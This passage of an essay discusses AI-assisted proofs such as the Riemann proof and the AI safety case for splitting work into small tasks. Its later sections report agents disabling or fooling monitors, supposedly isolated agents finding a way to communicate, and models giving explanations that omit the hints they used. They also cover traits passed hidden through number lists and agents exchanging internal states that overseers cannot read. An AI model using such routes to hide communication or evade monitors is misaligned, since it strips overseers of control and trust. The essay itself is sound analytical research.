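The only mathematics the checkers had to understand was the final statement. Checking a proof therefore doesn't require one person to understand the whole problem, at least where a proof assistant can do the work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as shifting from the referee to the Lean compiler.

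This trust covers only what the computer has checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an earlier OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow. The result came with a written proof and a Lean proof, and they found that the two did not correspond. Someone who studied the written proof to learn why the theorem holds would have been reading an argument that no computer had checked.

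### What people understood in the first two weeks

Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Alpöge's four-page note did little to clarify the proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

Outsiders soon worked out the general plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. The first, by far the hardest, uses the chains of theta lifts and other tools to show that certain sums over primes stay below roughly √x throughout long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict this bound. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function. Any zero with real part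 below 1/2 would have a mirror image with real part above 1/2, which the second step rules out, so every zero must have real part 1/2.

Specialists already understood the second and third steps well. The first remained obscure, as Rubinstein's own guide shows. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it had 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some supporting estimates. It then reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in classical language, but does not prove any of them outright.

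On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so much of the original was evidently not essential to the argument. They also made a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. By 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne was lecturing on the proof in Cambridge, where hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing, had predicted that distilling the ideas would take years. It still might, since a shorter formal proof is not an explanation, but people made a much faster start than one would expect with a proof of 17 million lines.

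Some mathematicians thought that Alpöge should have waited. Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). Persiflage wrote that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but that the proof and the understanding are now separate. Persiflage borrowed an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge took a book containing a proof off the shelf of a library that holds every possible book, but later regretted the wording because it made Alpöge sound passive. The image also makes the search sound too easy, because finding a particular book in such a library requires a very good idea of where to look. Alpöge and Claude had such an idea long before they had a proof.

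De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and gain understanding from. By that definition, the original code was not a proof. But thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them whether or not they call the code a proof. In that respect the theorem works like a module, which people can use without understanding its internals.

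### Proofs from a single prompt

OpenAI released about 720 papers on 6 October 2026. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results in them, most from a single prompt, and contrasted this with Alpöge's months of guiding Claude. No person seems to have steered the work towards the answer for most of these results, which suggests that a proof can be found without a human mind that holds the whole problem.

This does not show that separate workers with partial views can do the same, because a prompt is only the request that starts the work. The work that follows might be one long chain of reasoning or a thousand agents passing each other notes, and these would be very different evidence about such workers.

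The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was a long-open problem about quantum computers. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions about large inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. A system could spend that time on one line of argument or on thousands of short attempts.

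More is known about a smaller result from August 2026, which came from asking an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem about the zeta function. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude went through 650 ideas that did not work and delegated vetting to 60 subagents. At least some of the checking was therefore divided among many workers, much as Cognition has one agent write code and another, new to it, review it. Anthropic says that Alpöge and a colleague then examined Claude's work to understand it, while another employee and Claude translated it into Lean, so understanding the result and checking it were separate jobs for different people.

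Experts now understand some of these proofs. Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that human experts had gone through the proof of his conjecture and understood it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports the same about OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. In both cases people came to understand a proof they had not found, so their understanding did not have to come before the proof.

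Many of the other October results were harder to use. Huiberts (2026) says in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already known. She accuses OpenAI of neglecting this duty and failing to credit earlier work, and says that some of the papers contain errors serious enough to require retraction. Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet put many of these results through his last two tests. Readers of an unchecked, poorly explained paper have to find the mistakes themselves and may have to redo much of the work.

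### A theorem with about a hundred authors

Long before AI, mathematicians had accepted a proof that hardly anyone could hold in mind. It established the classification theorem, which states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians proved the theorem over several decades, in hundreds of papers totaling more than 10,000 pages.

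One person, Daniel Gorenstein, did have an overview. In 1972 he set out a programme for finishing the proof, and he then did much to coordinate the work. His role resembled that of the planners in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, except that he was planning a proof that did not yet exist. The classification is therefore strong evidence that no one person needs to know all the details of a deep proof, but much weaker evidence that a group can manage without anyone who sees how the parts fit together.

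The division of labour also produced a serious mistake. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved this case in 2004, in about 1,200 pages. As with the hotel walkways in Kansas City, people had assumed that somebody else had done the work. A proof assistant would have shown from the start that the case was unproved.

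A reader of Persiflage's post defended Alpöge by pointing out that nobody understands the full proof of the classification either. The comparison is only partly fair, because at least one person understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, and others could ask them about it. No one understood large parts of the Riemann proof when it was released. Human understanding can still be lost as the people who have it grow old, which is partly why a small group of specialists has been publishing a shorter, more unified proof of the classification since 1994.

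### Why mathematicians want to digest proofs

The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only a means to it. He had learned this partly from a mistake early in his career, when he quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He wrote up his results in a way that few people could learn from, and left little for others to work out. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject because word had spread that he was solving all its problems, though Thurston thought plenty of good ones remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he spent much more effort on teaching people how he thought, and the field grew.

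Thurston also observed that two specialists can often convey an idea to each other in a few minutes with gestures and sketches, while the same idea takes an hour in a lecture and may take an expert days to absorb from a paper. If he was right, a written brief is a poor way to pass on a new mathematical idea, even between people who share nearly all their training.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, applies Thurston's view to a time when proofs are plentiful. Solving open problems used to be a reasonable measure of progress because the work also produced techniques, students and textbooks. AI can now produce the solutions without the rest. Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can check them, then checked proofs to pile up faster than people can explain them, with similar backlogs at each later stage up to the textbooks. He therefore wants mathematicians to give less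 credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, the later stages from exposition to inclusion in textbooks.

Tao argues that when a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. He calls this "natural friction" and thinks it is one of the main ways a field passes on tacit knowledge. As a young man he worked his way through a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain and came to understand how Bourgain thought. An AI system that polishes every step equally may produce a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

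This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from one very gifted reader's experience. The physicists who tried to build the laser Collins studied had plenty of difficulty with the journal articles, and much of it only misled them. Tao also regrets that users can't see AI systems' false starts, but companies could partly fix that by publishing records of the systems' work. Number theorists might learn more from Claude's 650 failed ideas than they did from the paper.

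Tao proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers even a formally verified proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs announced together by how well digested they were, and placed the Riemann result last. Alpöge could hardly have given such a talk that day, but a strict rule would also have kept the code from Rubinstein and the others who began to explain it within hours. The rule makes more sense for journals than for releases of this kind. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, has a milder rule that requires contributors to disclose how much of a text AI wrote and how much of it they understood.

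*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) raises a sharper objection, doubting that digestion will remain a human job. After an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, Tao posted a digestion of it on his blog. He said the post reported thoughts he had got from AI. The first week of work on the Riemann proof supports the objection, since AI systems helped to write both Rubinstein's guide and the shorter Lean proof. But an explanation prepared with AI can still be useful. If Rubinstein can answer a new question about the proof after writing his guide, he has learned something, even if AI drafted the text.

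### Whether a trained model counts as one mind

The Riemann proof shows that a group can find a deep argument before anyone understands every part of it. A weaker requirement may still hold, that the decisive connection between two ideas has to form somewhere both are available, such as a person's head, a neural network or a single page of notes. Nothing in the mathematics of 2026 contradicts this, and Alpöge's account fits it well.

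A trained model is unusually well suited to connecting ideas from different areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few if any people know all of it well, but every copy of Claude starts with a good deal of it. This partly answers Byrnes's complaint that a worker with a brief never hears the remark that would have reminded them of something useful. A copy given a brief about repeated zeros may connect it to theta lifts even if the brief's writer had never heard of them.

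The copies share one mind in this sense, but a new copy would not know what Alpöge and Claude learned in October about their simplified case unless it got that from Alpöge or from a file. Copies working as a group therefore have the same background knowledge, but each lacks what the others have learned in their own work until that is passed on.

For this reason the 2026 proofs provide very little evidence about workers who each *know* only a part of the subject. They are better evidence about workers who know nearly all of it but each *see* only a part of the project, but only if the work really was divided. Researchers could test the effect of seeing only a part directly by giving a model the same total computing time, in each of two runs, to prove a theorem first proved after its training ended, such as the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. One run would keep a long continuous record of the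 work. The other would use thousands of short-lived copies that exchange messages of a few hundred words. Lean could check the answers from both, so the researchers could tell which method found a proof without having to understand it.

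## Whether deep tacit skill in each worker defeats the safety case for small tasks

Physicists who couldn't build a laser from journal articles often managed it after visiting someone who had built one. Workers who each do a small task can still use a skill that won't fit in a written brief, if each of them already has it. Language models make this easy, because developers can train one model at great expense and then copy it. But the skill is then stored in the model's weights, and researchers can read only a little of what the weights encode. People who wanted small tasks for safety therefore have to choose between workers who lack the skill and workers whose skill is mostly hidden from inspection.

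Small tasks offer overseers several kinds of protection, and a highly trained worker weakens some of them much more than others.

| Protection | What overseers gain | What a highly trained worker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Readable messages | They can follow the work from step to step | They can read the answer, but not reasons that the worker cannot or does not state |
| A short horizon | No worker has time to carry out a long plan | Copies with the same aim could each contribute a step without discussing it |
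| Little memory | No worker can build up secret knowledge during the project | The worker brings whatever it learned in training |
| Few possible inputs | They can test a good share of what the worker will ever see | Skilled judgment often needs a detailed brief, and nobody can test all possible detailed briefs |

### How much a worker may read

Christiano worked out the last of these protections in the most detail. In *Universality and security amplification*, he worries about attacks, meaning messages that make a normally cooperative worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. If each copy of the worker goes wrong by chance on one day in a million, the others can outvote it, but adding copies doesn't help against an attack, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade all of them.

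His remedy is to split each question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. To measure simplicity, he imagines someone making up questions at random. If µ(Q) is the chance that they come up with question Q, its complexity in bits is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

A question that turns up once in 10^8 random tries has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that turns up once in 10^30 has about 100. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions would include no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but fairly unsafe assuming this of 10^30 questions. He didn't know at what point between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

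Both numbers are guesses, but people could test the lower one. Christiano estimates that ten people could try about two million questions a year, so 10^8 questions would take them 50 years. He also thinks that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them at least ten to a thousand times as often as random questions would, which cuts the equivalent search to five years or less. Trying 10^30 questions would take about 30 trillion years, even at a billion questions a second.

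William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, used these numbers to distinguish two versions of iterated amplification that people had been confusing. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on a question and reads as much as they can in that time. A low-bandwidth overseer responds only to a fixed set of possible inputs, perhaps 10^8 of them, and passes anything longer to other workers without looking at it.

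The second kind of overseer sees very little. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000² = 10^8 phrases of two words and 10^28 phrases of seven words. Saunders estimates that these two limits correspond to roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, which is more predictable than random words. By this standard, Ought's ten-minute volunteers were high-bandwidth workers, and so is any AI agent with a context window of 200,000 tokens. Nearly all the experiments on divided work have therefore tested high-bandwidth workers, who lack the protection of seeing very little.

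Christiano also has to show that splitting a question makes it simpler. Suppose that every question leads to 16 subquestions, and that the person making up questions spends half the time picking a random subquestion of another random question. If M equally likely questions could lead to the same subquestion Q′, then

µ(Q′) ≥ M µ(Q) / 32,

so Q′ is sure to be simpler than Q once M is more than 32. "When did this happen?" passes easily, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. A subquestion that explains exactly what the project is for will usually fail. The safety argument thus favors briefs that leave out context, and missing context is what sent one of Anthropic's subagents to research the wrong semiconductor shortage.

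### Replacing the person with a table

A low-bandwidth overseer has no memory and a fixed set of inputs, so people could record its response to each input in a table and use the table instead. At ten minutes per response, a thousand people working full time could fill in 10^8 entries in a little over eight years. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

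The table can still contain some tacit knowledge. An entry might record that a two-word phrase sounds wrong to a native speaker who can't say why. But the table excludes skills that people can use only when they see something large. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long debated Christiano's ideas, gave translation as an example. A translator has learned from many sentences and may be able to access that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it.

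The French word *avocat* means both "avocado" and "lawyer", so a worker who sees only the first word of "L'avocat était trop mûr" ("The avocado was too ripe") has to ask what the rest is about. Asking works for a well-known ambiguity like this one because the worker knows there is something to ask, but it works badly for tone or irony, which a translator may notice only on reading the whole passage.

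Christiano accepted the example and wrote, "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway." He expected translations to get worse, and thought the system might eventually have no knowledge of French and have to recommend a dictionary. It could then consult outside sources, including human translators, and store the results, but this stored knowledge could be as hard to read as a trained network. He said he had isolated the problem but had not eliminated it.

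Dai's deeper worry was that good intentions may depend on tacit knowledge too. Someone who wants to help has to work out what a request means, what the person would object to, and when to check with them. Much of this skill comes from seeing the whole request and knowing people well. Workers who see only fragments may become too literal, in which case dividing the work would make the system less safe as well as less able. Learning this skill from human experts doesn't obviously help, because a large exchange could expose the expert to an attack and small ones may leave out what matters.

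Dai imagines a user asking an AI system to make money, and the system hacking into a bank without realising that the user would think this wrong. Christiano regards this as a failure of competence. He would call the system uncooperative only if it hid the hack because it expected the user to object. He also thinks even a fairly limited system could learn to avoid such an obvious mistake. The distinction is useful because a system that misunderstands people but reports honestly gives them a chance to correct it, though this is less reassuring when the first mistake does serious harm.

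### Settling an argument with one pixel

Christiano tried a game to test whether image recognition can be split into tiny pieces, which seems impossible because people recognise a cat at a glance. Two players see a picture and argue about it in front of a judge who can't see it. One might say that the animal is a cat because it has pointed ears, and support this by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear. The players keep supporting their claims with simpler ones until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily. If so, a tree of workers could follow the same claims in reverse, from pixels to "cat".

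OpenAI ran a simpler test in 2018, asking a program to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two players who could see the whole digit took turns choosing pixels to support rival answers, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. Players who see everything can therefore greatly help a judge who sees very little.

But the players could see everything, so this is good evidence about checking an answer and weaker evidence about finding one. Someone who played a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs also found that one pixel was not enough to show whether an animal had whiskers. Players sometimes agreed about the colours but disagreed about what they meant. A player who knew that dogs don't have tortoiseshell coats had a strong argument, but a judge who didn't know this couldn't tell it from a confident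 lie.

### When good workers make a bad group

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky used his one-day workers to argue that the group may be dangerous even if every worker is honest and every input is safe, because an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands.

For example, suppose a transit company asks one worker how it measures passenger satisfaction, and the worker correctly answers that it counts complaints. The company asks another worker how to reduce the number of complaints, and that worker suggests removing the complaints form from the front page of the website. Both workers answered honestly, but together their answers give the company a plan that would make it easier to ignore dissatisfied passengers.

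Christiano himself describes the same danger. If a group asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?", it will single-mindedly pursue its estimate of the user's wishes, even where the estimate is wrong. He also worries that ideas good at spreading through the group could come to control it.

Christiano replies to Yudkowsky that systems become dangerous for particular reasons, when something in them searches hard for ways to achieve the wrong goal. He hopes to start with weak workers who do no such searching, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He does not claim that good parts always make a good whole. He agrees that amplification works only if a group can become more capable in this way, and that nobody has shown it can.

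Highly skilled workers are better at recognizing harm when they see only part of a problem, but it is harder to show that the workers themselves are safe. A worker who knew how companies manipulate their own statistics would probably object to hiding the complaints form, even in a short task. However, Christiano's argument starts with weak workers whose thinking contains no dangerous search, and developers can't easily establish that about a model that has learned most of number theory.

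### Knowledge that a model uses but does not report

Christiano later described something very like tacit knowledge in AI systems. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what Alice will say next. The model may do this by tracking what she is thinking. The developer can check its predictions against what she says but can't check a report of her thoughts, so the training doesn't teach the model to give one. Christiano calls such information inaccessible.

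Training the model to answer questions about Alice's thoughts as well, and penalising implausible or inconsistent answers, might not fix this, because the model could do well by working out which answers would satisfy the trainer. That may be easier to learn than honest reporting, which requires putting the model's picture of Alice into words. If the model understands the trainer well enough, it can pass any test the trainer thinks of. It differs from a pianist who can't explain their fingering but presumably would if they could, because it has learned to give a convincing explanation whether or not it is true.

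Christiano thought that developers who ignored inaccessible information would fall behind. He compared them to a company that makes every decision by testing easily measured results. It would let its code decay, use up its customers' goodwill and do no research, because none of these losses would show up in the tests. Although he had proposed amplification himself, he concluded that it probably could not make AI safe on its own, since a tree of questions would never produce some of what a trained model knows. He still thought it was the best concrete plan available.

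In early 2022 he and his colleagues offered prizes for ways to elicit a model's latent knowledge (ELK). According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, they received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, and paid out $274,000. They were pleased with the quality, but most proposals explored approaches they had already considered.

### Judging the steps

Ought's answer is to avoid training that rewards a system for convincing results. For someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them, Ought suggests stating the question precisely, searching for studies, checking whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, and combining those that pass. Developers can train a model for each step on examples that people understand.

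Developers could also train all the steps together, adjusting every model whenever users rate the final answer highly. The model that searches for studies might then learn to find the ones that lead to popular answers, and "search" would no longer describe what it does. Ought admits that training everything together could almost always improve the score on any one measure. It also notes that vision and language systems were first built as separate steps, and that systems trained as a whole then performed better.

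Mathematics is a partial exception. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that feedback on each step of a solution worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone, even when the researchers judged by final answers. But mathematical steps are unusually easy to judge, and the steps all came from one model that could see the whole problem.

Ought also argues that limited computing power and memory make hidden knowledge less of a risk. The danger is greatest when a model can do the equivalent of developing a new branch of science that people can't follow, and a small model is less able to do that. This argument seems right for a model that only checks whether a study was randomised, but it is much less reassuring when the worker needs deep skill. Clearing a worker's context after each task stops it from developing a secret theory during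 the project, but whatever it learned in training stays in its weights.

*Thoughts on process-based supervision* makes a more modest claim for a related proposal, in which people approve an AI system's actions in advance and its training does not reward it for the results. The paper claims that this mainly helps developers avoid accidentally rewarding dangerous behavior. That benefit remains even if the worker is highly skilled, because the developer still decides what to reward, but the method doesn't show what goals the worker already has.

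### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers could learn more about a skilled worker from this reasoning than from its answer alone. To test how much the reasoning reveals, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39 per cent.

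*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection is reasonable because no short explanation can include everything that affected an answer, though the paper's experiments used only small models. But an overseer may need what the explanation omits. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" for this reason and that found models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

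Hard tasks give more reason for optimism. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for these tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work. The monitors companies used caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality, and agents could disable or fool some of them.

But how hard a task is depends on who does it. If training turns long chains of reasoning into quick judgments, as practice did for Ramanujan, a more skilled worker may write down less reasoning for the same task. Splitting the task further could make this worse, because each piece becomes easy enough to answer without writing any.

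Overseers also depend on workers staying apart, but METR (2026) reported in August that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Even messages that people can read may carry information they can't detect. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the plain lists of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

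The researchers got a similar result with a model they had trained to behave badly. They filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but a copy trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different weights. This suggests that the numbers pushed the copy's weights in the same direction as the first model's, rather than containing a message that any reader could decode.

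This finding is a serious problem for iterated amplification, which trains each new system on the output of an earlier one. An overseer could approve every question and answer and still pass on a trait nobody had noticed. It matters less for workers who only exchange messages during a project, because reading a message doesn't change a model's weights. Developers could also train the new system from a different starting point, though that would be less convenient than copying.

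### Agents that stop writing to each other

Some developers have started to let agents exchange internal states instead of text. A language model's choice of word leaves out most of what the model computed, including the alternatives and how uncertain the choice was. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) estimates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal state has a raw capacity of over 40,000. At 16 bits per token, matching that capacity would take 2,500 tokens, or about 1,900 words. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since much of an internal state may be useless to the receiving agent.

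Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams of agents that work roughly as follows:

1. The first agent reads the problem. As it does so, each layer of the network stores numbers for each token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the model's cache.
2. The agent reasons without words, by feeding its last internal state back in as the next input.
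3. It passes the whole cache to the next agent, which continues from there.
4. Only the last agent writes its answer as text.

Zou and colleagues compared these teams with single agents and with teams whose agents wrote to each other. Across nine tests, the largest gain in accuracy over either was 14.6 per cent. These teams worked about four times as fast as the teams that used text and produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens. Their average gain in accuracy over the teams that used text was modest, at 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points according to *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026), and in at least one case the teams that used text did slightly better.

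Passing on the whole cache also gives the second agent everything the first one read, so the two are no longer workers who each see only a part. *CacheBack* avoids this by sending a shorter internal message based on what the receiver asks for. With models of the same size, this scored 7.3 to 20.7 points higher than sending text on one test of combining facts from many documents. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) extends the approach to agents built on different models, and reports better accuracy than sending text on three tests for all six pairs of models.

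These results suggest that agents lose something useful when they write to each other, and that some of it can be passed on in another form. Agents could perhaps share the kind of half-formed hunch that Polanyi thought a scientist could not put into words. But people can't read these internal messages. Liu warns that checking only the text can miss tampering with the cache, and suggests sending a short readable statement with each internal message. The statement would help only if overseers could confirm that it matched the internal message, which is again Christiano's problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

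### Limits that work without understanding the worker

A worker's skill is much less of a threat to overseers when they can check the product without understanding how the worker made it. The people who checked the Riemann proof had to understand only the final statement, however much number theory Claude knew. Lean checks lemmas mechanically, so a worker can't get a false one accepted through persuasion. Overseers can also limit a worker's money, tools and access without understanding how the worker thinks, just as a bank can cap a trader's daily losses without knowing how the trader picks stocks.

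Supporters of small tasks can also argue that critics should compare a model doing small tasks with the same model running a whole project, because developers will use highly trained models either way. A model that sees one part of a project for ten minutes has the same weights as one that runs the whole project for a month, but it has far fewer opportunities to do harm. On this view, small tasks only need to reduce the risk from a skilled worker, not eliminate it.

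This is a good argument for keeping the limits, but it gives up much of the original promise that people could judge the work by reading it. Most work also has no equivalent of Lean. Yudkowsky points out that people can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it does only that, since it might also use the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Tests can confirm the wanted behavior, but a skilled worker has more ways to add something that no test covers.

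Suppose a worker trained on thousands of transit systems recommends closing a station and gives three sensible reasons. The overseers can check each reason, but can't tell whether those reasons led to the recommendation or the worker found them afterwards. If they reject everything the worker can't fully justify, they lose the skill they wanted. They could instead trust the worker because its earlier advice turned out well, but then they are judging by outcomes, which Ought hoped to avoid. For a plan that takes thirty years to show its effects, they may also have no earlier outcomes to judge by.
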